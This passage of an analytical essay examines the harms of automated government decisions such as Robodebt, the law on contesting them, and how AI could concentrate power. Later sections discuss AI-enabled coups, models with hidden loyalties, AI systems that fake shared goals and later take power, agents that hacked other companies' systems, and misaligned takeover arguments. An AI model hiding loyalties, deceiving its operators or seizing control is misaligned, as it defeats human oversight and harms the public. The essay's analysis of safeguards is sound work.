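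The system then sent the recipient a request to explain the discrepancy, and anyone who failed to explain it was given a debt. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

People could contest these debts, and some won. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) reports that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, and that the government continued the scheme despite those rulings and its own legal advice. Each successful appeal therefore helped only the person who brought it. Many recipients never won an appeal. The Federal Court described a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between them and the government.

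The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient. Others began a class action, which settled in 2021 for A$112 million. At the time, the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then made thousands of documents public, and recipients used them to reopen the case. In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a new settlement with up to A$475 million in compensation. It covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had contributed to the death.

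In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The scheme's income averaging was simple enough for anybody to follow once they knew about it, but officials hid it from ministers and the public. Beach quotes the commission's finding that the proposal sent to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change. Elected ministers approved the scheme, so answering to voters didn't prevent it, although a newly elected government did set up the commission.

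### Dutch childcare benefits and American nursing care

The Dutch tax administration advanced parents money for childcare and checked their claims later. A self-learning program gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the scores had unlawfully depended partly on whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials didn't know why an application had scored highly.

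The program selected parents for investigation, but officials decided the outcome. They often reclaimed a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. An early official estimate was that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the compensation scheme has since recognised many more. Parents could appeal, but the highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing practice until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the affair. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

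In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, a private American health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the program's estimates to stop paying for nursing care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let the breach of contract claims go ahead. He did not decide whether the allegations were true or order the company to stop using the program.

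No court had then established how many patients the program affected. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 10.9% of requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, but this doesn't show that the program caused the rise. Patients can appeal, but the lawsuit alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders did, and that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. Patients who appeal probably have unusually strong cases, so this doesn't mean that 90% of all refusals were wrong. But if the 0.2% figure is accurate, nearly every refusal stood.

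These were crude systems. Robodebt's automation "involved a system of business rules", according to the commission's report, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says it was not technically AI. The Dutch program did learn from data, but the harshest part of the process was a rule that people applied. The cases show that people become subordinate to automated decisions when the operator makes them prove an error, hides the rule and ignores rulings against it. They don't show what superhuman accuracy would add. A far more accurate system would have spared most of these people, but the rest would have been no better able to defend themselves.

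### What the law requires

European law has restricted automated decisions since 1995, when a directive gave people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, continues that right. It allows exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person is still entitled to human intervention, and can express their view and contest the decision.

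Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an operator could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA refused to disclose the weight of each factor and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On this reading, Article 22 still applies to a bank whose loan officer approves every recommendation.

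In February 2025, the same court addressed the secrecy that worried Danaher. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of her credit score. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. An agency that claims trade secrecy has to show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

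California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, a law on dismissal, on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a broader version in October 2025 because he found it "overly broad", as Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said in a press release from his office that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans".

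According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence such as personnel files and interviews. The employer can't use an output that this person finds inaccurate or can't corroborate. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on a system and, on request, describe the data about the employee that the system used.

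The law gives the employee no right to appeal to the employer. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed an earlier provision letting workers sue for damages. They also replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped references to "deactivation", the term for cutting off a gig worker's account. According to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the new law does not cover hiring and promotion, which the vetoed bill did.

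How much protection is left depends partly on what "primarily relies" means, which the statute doesn't define, according to The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. In an enforcement case, an employer that used a system has to show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But a reviewer may corroborate a decision using the same data that the system used, and a manager who agrees after looking at the same attendance record has added no information.

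### Contesting a more accurate system

The GDPR and the California law both let a person overrule a machine without requiring that person to be more accurate than the machine. If reviewers are less accurate than the system, a right to human review could leave claimants as a group worse off.

Appeals differ from routine checks, however, because people choose which decisions to appeal. In the benefits office, 200 of every 10,000 refusals are wrong. Suppose a caseworker who reviews a refusal reaches the right answer 88% of the time, whether or not the system did. If she reviews all 10,000, she corrects 176 errors and wrongly overturns 1,176 correct refusals. Now suppose she reviews only appeals, and half of the wrongly refused people appeal but only 2% of the others do. She then reviews 100 wrong refusals and 196 correct ones. She corrects 88 errors and wrongly overturns about 24 correct refusals,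 so the appeals improve the results even though she is right less often than the system, which is right 98% of the time.

Appeals help a caseworker find wrongful refusals because claimants know things about their own lives that may be missing from the system's data, and they use that knowledge when they decide whether to appeal. Claimants need to be told the reasons for a refusal, since otherwise they can't tell whether the office made a mistake. Appealing also has to be easy enough that people do it. If only 0.2% of the wrongly refused appealed, the caseworker would hardly ever see an error she could correct.

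The arrangement would still fail if the system were accurate enough. If only 10 refusals in 10,000 were wrong and people appealed at the same rates, the caseworker would correct about four errors and overturn 24 correct refusals. An office that considers refusing an entitled person six times as bad as paying someone who isn't entitled would find the benefit and harm about equal. If the system were any more accurate, accuracy could not justify a second human opinion on the same question.

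But a reviewer can deal with many challenges without predicting anything better than the machine. The Australian tribunal ruled that the law didn't allow the government to create a debt by averaging, so the Robodebt system would have been just as unlawful if it had averaged perfectly. A claimant may also say that the office has confused her with someone else, and the reviewer can then have the record corrected and the system run again. Or she may object to the objective, for example because it gives too much weight to avoiding overpayments and too little to making sure people aren't left without money.

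As automated decisions become more accurate, the right to contest them is therefore easiest to defend as a right to challenge facts, rules and objectives. To reduce domination, a successful challenge must also be able to change the rule for everyone, which individual appeals against Robodebt failed to do. The Royal Commission recommended a clear path to review and said departments should publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Claimants would still depend on experts, as Danaher would object, but they could choose among experts who disagree with the office and with one another. They have no such choice when only the office can explain how its system works.

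The right is weakest where a decision consists almost entirely of a prediction about one person. If a system rates a man as likely to commit fraud next year, he has no false record to correct and may have no unlawful rule to challenge. He can say he won't commit fraud, but someone who intended to would say the same. He can still argue that the state should not stop a person's benefits for something that person hasn't done, however good the prediction is, but he needs a court or legislature with the power to act on that argument.

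## Control in the hands of those who operate the systems

The argument's sixth claim is that control will pass to the few who operate the systems. A benefits agency that automates its decisions gains power over claimants, but courts and legislatures can still restrain it. If a few operators gained control across a whole society, there might be nobody left to restrain them. Wiener feared something similar in 1950. Recent writers have tried to explain how it could happen, starting from the fact that rulers and owners have always needed other people's help.

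### Orders that need other people

A president who wants to jail his opponents needs officials to draw up charges, police to make arrests and guards to run the prisons. A factory owner needs workers. Any of these people can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Large undertakings need many such people. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon.

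Suppose an unlawful order needs ten people to carry it out, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If obedient machines fill five of the posts, the order's chance of success rises to about 33%, and if they fill nine, to 80%. The chance rises because fewer people are in a position to refuse, even though each remaining person is as likely to refuse as before.

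Real people don't decide independently. Soldiers are more likely to obey if they expect everyone else to. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, observes that coups often succeed by creating the impression that nobody can stop them. If all ten people always made the same choice, they would comply 80% of the time, and replacing nine of them with machines would not change that rate. Assuming independence therefore overstates how much protection a large number of people gives and how much of that protection is lost when machines replace them.

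However, people may also act alike because some orders are obviously worse than others. Suppose half of a ruler's unlawful orders look lawful, and each person refuses them 5% of the time. The other half are plainly criminal, and each person refuses them 35% of the time. The average refusal rate is still 20%. The table gives the chance that an order succeeds.

| | Ten people | Nine machines and one person |
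|---|---|---|
| Order looks lawful | 60% | 95% |
| Order is plainly criminal | 1% | 65% |
| Average of the two | 31% | 80% |

On average, the ten people are a weaker check than they would be if they decided independently. But they stop nearly all the criminal orders, and replacing them makes the most difference for those orders.

A ruler can also replace people who refuse. If he can try a second candidate for every post, each post has a 96% chance of going to someone who complies, and the order succeeds about 66% of the time. But looking for replacements takes time, and everyone who refuses can warn others.

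There is some historical evidence that refusal matters. According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. Wealth and long habit may also explain part of this difference.

### How a small group could seize power

In an analysis from Forethought, a research organisation, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can run robots in place of soldiers. They think such AI would make coups easier in three ways.

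Institutions could adopt AI systems that are loyal to their leaders, even without anyone plotting it. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military robots to obey him. If the developer trains the robots to follow both the law and his orders, without specifying which takes priority, they may obey him even when his orders are illegal. In a war, the army would be more likely to deploy them before anyone had dealt with this problem.

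A system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while actually serving somebody else. In 2025, developers could train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Forethought expects hidden loyalties to become harder to detect as AI improves, especially if AI systems do most of the work to build their successors and few people see how they do it. Outside auditors would also struggle to detect them if their own AI were much weaker than the developer's.

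The third is that a few people could have capabilities that nobody else has. Companies have good reasons to keep powerful hacking tools from the public, and even from most of their staff. But a chief executive might demand unrestricted access, and fewer employees would need access if the company automated its research. Restrictions that keep these tools from criminals also keep them from nearly everyone who might resist the people who have them.

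Heads of state, senior military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to attempt a coup. A head of state has legal authority over the armed forces but may depend on others for the technology, while an AI executive has the technology but no army. Neither would necessarily need to control all of a country's forces. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene.

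A leader could also use AI to dismantle checks on power without any soldiers. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. A tax office that can audit one return in a hundred has to choose its targets, and its auditors may object if told to target the president's critics. With cheap AI auditors that follow such orders, the office could audit every critic and leave the president's supporters alone.

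Many of Forethought's proposed safeguards would restore other people's ability to refuse. No single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Large operations might need approval from several officials, and a court might be able to veto them. In the example above, the unlawful order would succeed 33% of the time if the machines needed approval from five officials, compared with 80% when it needed one person. Armies should also buy AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would not be enough for a coup.

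Developers should train their systems to follow the law, let independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and secure the systems even against their own senior executives. They should tell legislators from all the major parties what their systems can do. The law should protect employees who report misconduct.

A leader planning a coup would try to remove these safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge this but argue that other powerful people would resist, since they could lose out to a rival. They also think many leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. However, sharing capabilities increases the risk of theft, because terrorists or foreign governments might steal a dangerous tool from any group that has it. Forethought therefore recommends sharing the most dangerous capabilities only with several trusted bodies.

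The analysis relies on scenarios and past coups, so it is better evidence of how an AI-enabled coup could happen than of how likely one is.

### Concentration without a coup

Power could also become concentrated slowly, without anyone seizing it by force. Hadshar describes how this might happen through wealth and control of information.

Like the oil states in Kulveit's comparison, a government that received most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its voters. In an extreme case, one company or country could become richer than the rest of the world combined. Today, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's output, and no country earns more than a quarter. If a company reached 1% and then grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would match the rest of the world after about 12 years and have 99% of the total after about 24.

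This is unlikely to happen by itself. The company would have to keep its advantage for two decades while competitors tried to copy its technology and governments tried to tax it or break it up. Hadshar considers these economic routes quite speculative, but thinks a determined group with privileged access to the most powerful AI might manage it.

People who were losing power would have reason to organise against this, but they would have to notice it first. AI companies and governments could keep their most important work secret, or events could move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People might rely on advice from AI systems that subtly favoured the companies that made them. A company could also run a separate lobbying campaign for each member of a legislature.

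Hadshar illustrates this with an invented council that oversees all American AI development. The executives of two companies have agenda control on a national scale without having to seize the council, because their systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members read. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagines elections continuing under such conditions, with people getting rich and voting for whoever offers them the best material benefits while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

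Researchers have studied control of information less than any other part of this account. Most of the effect in the persuasion experiments faded within months, which is a reason to doubt that a single campaign could keep a population docile for long. An assistant that people consulted every day could renew the effect, but nobody has tested this on the scale Hadshar imagines.

Power concentrated through AI might be unusually hard to reverse. Strikes don't work against an employer who needs no workers, and uprisings have less chance against an automated army. AI systems could also continue to pursue a dictator's goals after his death.

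### Competition and open models

Whether a small group can get far enough ahead to do any of this depends partly on how close its competitors are. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one measure of a model's abilities, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data from May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored about 159, and the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta each scored between 155 and 157. Only these few companies led, all of them American, and none was clearly ahead of the others because the differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

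A company that tried to use its AI against the public would face governments and competitors whose AI was about as good, which is a strong objection to the most extreme form of the sixth claim. Hadshar accepts that power may remain distributed for this reason, particularly if automating AI research speeds up progress only a little. But costs favour a small number of companies. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

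Open-weight models spread AI further because their developers publish the *weights*, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model. The developer can't take back or change the copies people already have. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The difference was 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

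A lag of a few months would make it hard for any company to keep an exclusive capability for long, but the figure probably understates the leading companies' advantage. They use new models internally for months before release, when the public can't test them. Small lags could also matter more in the future. If a company's AI made its research five times as fast and nobody else's sped up, a four-month lead would be worth 20 months of progress at today's pace.

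Access to a model also doesn't provide the computers to run it. A university that can run a hundred copies is still far behind a company that can run a million copies of the same model. Open weights therefore spread knowledge and technical skill more than they spread the power that comes from a large workforce.

### A dispute over military use

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, provides some evidence about whether AI companies can set limits on governments, or governments on AI companies. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its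 restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In February 2026, military officials threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to force Anthropic to comply, DW reported. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused, saying that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that AI was not yet reliable enough to run deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control. In March, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

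The department had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation because the government had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to prevent work the department considered authorised. The judges held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they did not doubt the company's good intentions.

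The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, and it may not be final. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request.

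So far, the government has not gotten Anthropic to lift the two restrictions, and Anthropic has not been able to make the government accept them. Judges restrained the government in one case and supported it in the other. This is some evidence that law still limits both sides, though the courts took months to rule, and the department was removing Claude from its systems in the meantime.

The dispute also tested one of Forethought's safeguards, contracts in which developers limit how governments may use their AI. Forethought correctly argued that a government could not change such terms by itself, but a government can look for another supplier. Suppose five companies could supply a surveillance system and each independently refuses with a probability of 0.8, four times the probability for the people in the earlier example. The chance that at least one agrees is still 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). One refusal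 can stop an order that needs ten people, but the government needs only one willing supplier. So although competition protects the public from a dominant company, it makes it harder for any company to restrain a government.

There is also a case for the government's position. People who fear rule by AI companies may not want a chief executive to decide what an elected government's army can do. Anthropic agrees that operational decisions belong to the military and says that its two exceptions concern broad areas of use. Someone could accept both exceptions as good policy and still want Congress to write them into law. A law would apply to every supplier, whereas a contract limits only what the government can do with one company's product.

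### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals court's ruling, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a voluntary agreement on how companies should control advanced AI. The leaders of Microsoft and several other companies attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

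IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An internal team is to check that these controls work and fix any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator is also to assess the controls, and an independent board committee is to oversee the whole process.

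These commitments would be useful if companies kept them, but nobody can enforce them in court. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

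The accord also addresses a different problem from the one in the sixth claim. Its stated purpose is to give the public confidence that the technology is "operating as intended". A system loyal only to a chief executive would be operating as that executive intended. A thorough auditor might still discover the loyalty, and an independent board committee could act on it. But none of the four layers restricts what executives may order their systems to do, or what a president may ask of the companies.

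### Systems that refuse orders

Replacing people with machines could preserve the check that people provide if developers built AI systems that refused unlawful orders. A ruler also could not pressure these systems by threatening family members, as he could with people. But copies of the same model tend to make the same choices, so if they replaced nine of ten people, the nine copies may add only one independent decision to that of the remaining person. If one refusal is enough to stop an unlawful order, and the model and the person each refuse 20% of the time, the order succeeds 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If the model refuses 90% of the time, the order succeeds only 8% of the time, compared with about 11% for ten people who decide independently and each refuse 20% of the time.

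However, this protection would be easy to lose, because anyone able to retrain the model could change all nine copies at once, whereas a ruler has to win over or replace nine people one at a time.

It is also difficult to specify what a system should refuse. Forethought points out that in a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what is legal, and that a system may have too little information about the situation to judge. Some steps towards a coup may be legal. A leader who controls the legislature can also change the law first, and a system that followed the law perfectly would then help him.

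Armies may not want weapons that can refuse orders. According to Forethought, today's military AI is designed to follow instructions, and its human operators are responsible for making sure those instructions are legal. A wrongful refusal during a battle could get people killed. The restrictions in the Anthropic dispute were few and openly declared, but the department still treated them as a reason to exclude the supplier. An army that wants complete obedience is unlikely to buy AI that sometimes refuses, unless the law requires the army to do so.

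A system that can refuse also gives some power to whoever decides what it refuses. If the developer decides alone, the system protects the public from the head of state, but the public has to trust the developer. Forethought recommends publishing the rules that guide a system's behaviour, as far as security allows, and letting several independent groups test whether the system follows them.

### When operators depend on their own systems

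The sixth claim depends on AI systems obeying their operators, but according to the fourth, people will lose control. If the systems obey, everyone else becomes subordinate to the operators. If the operators can't tell what their systems are doing or correct them, the operators become subordinate too.

Which of these happens depends on whether operators can take back the decisions they have delegated to the system. Bank managers who can no longer check their lending program's results or lend without it still have power over applicants, but they cannot correct the program.

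An operator can control some results and not others. Imagine a ruler whose AI systems run the army and the economy. He has told the army to keep him in power, and he can see every morning that it has. He has also told the systems to make the country prosperous, but everything he knows about the economy comes from them. He dominates his subjects but depends on systems whose economic decisions he can't check.

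Obedient systems can also lead to a loss of control, because the people who might refuse an order are often the same people who might notice a mistake. Suppose each of ten officials has a 20% chance of noticing that a system has begun to pursue the wrong objective. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is 89%. If machines replace nine of them and don't report the problem, the chance falls to 20%. A ruler who replaces his officials to make sure nobody refuses him also loses most of the people who could have warned him.

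Assuming independence is as unrealistic here as it was for refusals. A dictator's officials often hide bad news, so these figures may overstate what he loses. An honest AI system might tell him more than his officials did, but he would have few ways to find out whether it was honest.

Forethought considers a coup staged with AI systems that only pretend to share the goals of the person behind it. The coup might succeed at first, but the systems might later take power for themselves. 80,000 Hours suggests that this possibility could deter people from attempting a coup, since they would be arming something that might turn on them. But it deters only those who suspect their systems, and they would have little reason to suspect a system that hides its goals well.

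Operators' control is already imperfect. Hindustan Times, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. The agents were not under full control, but the companies discovered what had happened. Discovering it would have been harder if they had handed the investigation to the same agents.

The fear of losing control could concentrate power. If people believed competing companies were building AI nobody could control, they might want the government to put all the work into one secure project. Forethought accepts that this could reduce the pressure to rush and allow more investment in safety. But it would increase the risk of a coup, because nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to check its systems, and the government and army would depend on it for all their AI.

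Some safeguards would help with both problems. An independent auditor looking for hidden objectives could find one that an executive added deliberately or one that arose by accident in training. The auditor would need full access to the system and enough support from outside the company to publish the findings.

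## Whether this is the larger danger

If auditors and courts failed to restrain AI systems, those systems could end up in control, and neither the public nor the operators could correct them. The argument's fifth claim is that such a future would be bad by human values, and its seventh is that this danger is larger than the others people fear from AI. The seventh claim depends partly on the fifth, because losing control to AI would be a smaller danger if people then lived in comfort than if they lived in misery.

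### The case for giving up control

People have often used control badly. The United Nations estimates that nearly five million children die each year before the age of five, mostly from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. Governments start wars that ruin their own countries. If a well-designed system could prevent many of these deaths and wars, anyone who wanted people to stay in control would have to justify that position to the victims.

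Some experts have looked forward to such a change. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) collected predictions about who would control important decisions in 2035. Marcus Foth, a professor of urban informatics, wrote that it would be good if "the humans who are in control now" had lost control by then. His remark could also mean that other people, rather than machines, should take control.

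Jamais Cascio, of the Institute for the Future, described a society that gives machines' decisions more weight after seeing them outperform people. He thought this would be unwise with the AI of the time. But he noted that advocates of the idea could say we already live in a similar world, because company rules, regulations and many small choices add up to results that don't reflect human agency. On this view, handing decisions to machines would replace a process that nobody controls with a better one.

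### A country that nobody can steer

Imagine that a decision system has run a country for fifty years, setting taxes, planning hospitals and conducting foreign policy. Fewer children die, work is easier and people say they are happier. Everything people cared about when they installed the system has improved. They still choose their own friends, jobs and homes, but no vote, order or protest can change what the system does.

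The country is a success if judged by those results. Someone who still thinks this future is bad has to find a bad result the description leaves out, or show that human control matters apart from its results.

One possible omission is that people's values may need to change. Suppose Britain had installed such a system in 1750 and told it to pursue what leading citizens valued. Most of them accepted the slave trade, so the system might have made the trade more efficient, which they would have considered an improvement. Abolitionists began as a small minority and won by persuading Parliament, but under the system Parliament would have had no power to act. People today probably also hold some values that their descendants will find appalling, and we can't be sure which ones.

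A defender could answer that the system should follow people's values as they change. But then people could alter the country's course by changing their minds, so the future would not be entirely outside human control. The system would also have to leave people free to change their minds for their own reasons. If it selected most of what they read, it could shape their values to fit its plans and then satisfy those values perfectly.

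Errors are another problem. The example assumes good results, but nobody installing a real system could be certain of them. Neil Davies, another contributor to Pew Research Center's collection, warned that large autonomous systems tend to hide mistakes that people need to learn from.

A simple calculation shows how much the power to correct a system could be worth. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of having a good objective and producing 100 units of welfare a year, and a 10% chance of having a bad objective and producing none. People governing themselves produce 70 units a year. Over a century, self-government yields 7,000 units, while a permanent handover yields 9,000 on average (0.9 × 10,000). If people could recognise a bad objective and take back control after ten years, the average would rise to 9,630, because they would still get 90 years at 70 units if the objective were bad.

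On these figures, both kinds of delegation are better than none, and being able to reverse the decision adds 630 units. But people could wrongly take back control from a good system, and doing so after ten years would lose 2,700 units. If they did this to more than about 26% of good systems, a permanent handover would be better on average.

The result also depends on how much harm a system with a bad objective does. If it destroyed 200 units a year instead of producing none, a permanent handover would average 7,000, the same as self-government. A reversible handover would still average 9,430 if people never took control back from a good system.

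Control might also matter in itself. A woman whose parents choose her husband, career and home, and choose better than she would have, might be happier as a result and still reasonably complain that she had not lived her own life. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill made a related argument based on results. He rejected the saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed, because people with no say in their collective affairs would become passive, and their minds and morals would suffer. That objection might not apply to a system good enough to keep people active.

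The comparison is weaker for a whole country. One voter among 50 million already has almost no influence over national policy, and in the example she keeps her private choices. Citizens lose the power they have when they act together. That power is valuable, but it is hard to believe that keeping it would justify letting millions of children die.

The fifth claim is therefore too strong if it means that every future outside human control would be bad. A more defensible version is that such a future would be a dangerous gamble, because people could not correct mistakes, and that they would lose something of value even if it turned out well. This is closer to Christiano's view that the change would probably be for the worse.

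### Four meanings of "larger"

One danger can be larger than another because it is more likely, it would do more harm, people could not recover from it, or fewer people are working to prevent it. This table uses invented figures to show how the ranking depends on the measure.

| Danger | Chance this century | Deaths if it happens | Chance that the loss is permanent if it happens | Yearly spending on prevention |
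|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic engineered with AI | 10% | 50 million | 1% | $2 billion |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 3% | 8 billion | 100% | $200 million |
| Loss of control through delegation | 20% | 0 | 30% | $20 million |

Loss of control through delegation is the most likely of the three, but it causes no deaths. A takeover is the least likely but has the highest expected deaths, at 240 million compared with 5 million for the pandemic. The chance of a permanent loss is 6% for delegation (a 20% chance of losing control, multiplied by a 30% chance that the loss is permanent), 3% for a takeover and 0.1% for the pandemic. If people recovered from delegation more often, and only 10% of those losses were permanent, its figure would fall to 2% and a takeover would rank first.

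Comparing permanent losses also requires judging how bad each one is. Someone who considers extinction ten times as bad as living comfortably without control would treat the 6% chance as equivalent to a 0.6% chance of extinction, well below the 3% for a takeover. Someone who expects life without control to be miserable would rank the two differently.

When few people study a danger, that can be a good reason to spend the next million dollars on it, since the first researchers to study a problem may make the easiest progress, but the lack of research doesn't make the danger larger.

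Writers who make the seventh claim don't always specify which measure they mean. In The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, Sridharan, a corporate adviser, calls the surrender of human judgment the "more immediate danger". That describes how soon the surrender might happen and perhaps how likely it is, but not how bad it would be. Sridharan is sceptical of predictions of extinction because nobody has an empirical method for calculating its probability, but the same is true of permanent disempowerment. CBS News uses another measure in the headline of its article on gradual disempowerment, which it says "may be the hardest to stop".

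### Takeover by misaligned AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers whose individual effects they don't understand. Training rewards success at tasks, and it tends to produce systems that pursue goals because those systems succeed more often. But it gives developers no reliable way to choose the goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares think are extremely unlikely to match human values.

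Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict between humans and a superhuman AI to a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. A person can't predict Stockfish's moves but can predict that it will win. The two argue that the AI wouldn't need to hate people to harm them, because it would put the resources people need to survive to other uses. They want a worldwide halt to the development of general AI, possibly with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

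If they are right, the argument about delegation is mostly irrelevant. A capable enough system could take control before institutions had time to hand it over, and an army that kept people in charge of every weapon might still lose. But their conclusion depends on how far a system's goals would differ from what its developers intended, and on how quickly it could gain a decisive advantage. The science writer Adam Becker, reviewing the book in *The Atlantic*, wrote that they had not made an evidence-based scientific case.

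Evidence that a takeover is unlikely wouldn't necessarily weaken the argument about delegation. If developers learned to give AI systems the goals they intended, a takeover would become less likely, but people would have better reason to trust the systems and would probably delegate more to them.

### Misuse and incompetence

People who see deliberate misuse as the greatest danger don't need to assume that AI makes better decisions than people, or that anyone delegates decisions to it. A person who wants to cause a pandemic needs only a system that explains how to make the pathogen. Suppose AI enables 50 million people to attempt this, and one in ten million tries each year. If each of those five attempts has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10% a year.

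Such an attack could kill more people than a gradual loss of control and could happen much sooner. But unless it killed nearly everyone, the survivors would still govern themselves and could rebuild.

Misuse also receives more attention from governments. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes an American executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, issued after reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. According to TechTarget, policymakers treat concentration of power far less urgently. This supports the view that dangers related to delegation are relatively neglected.

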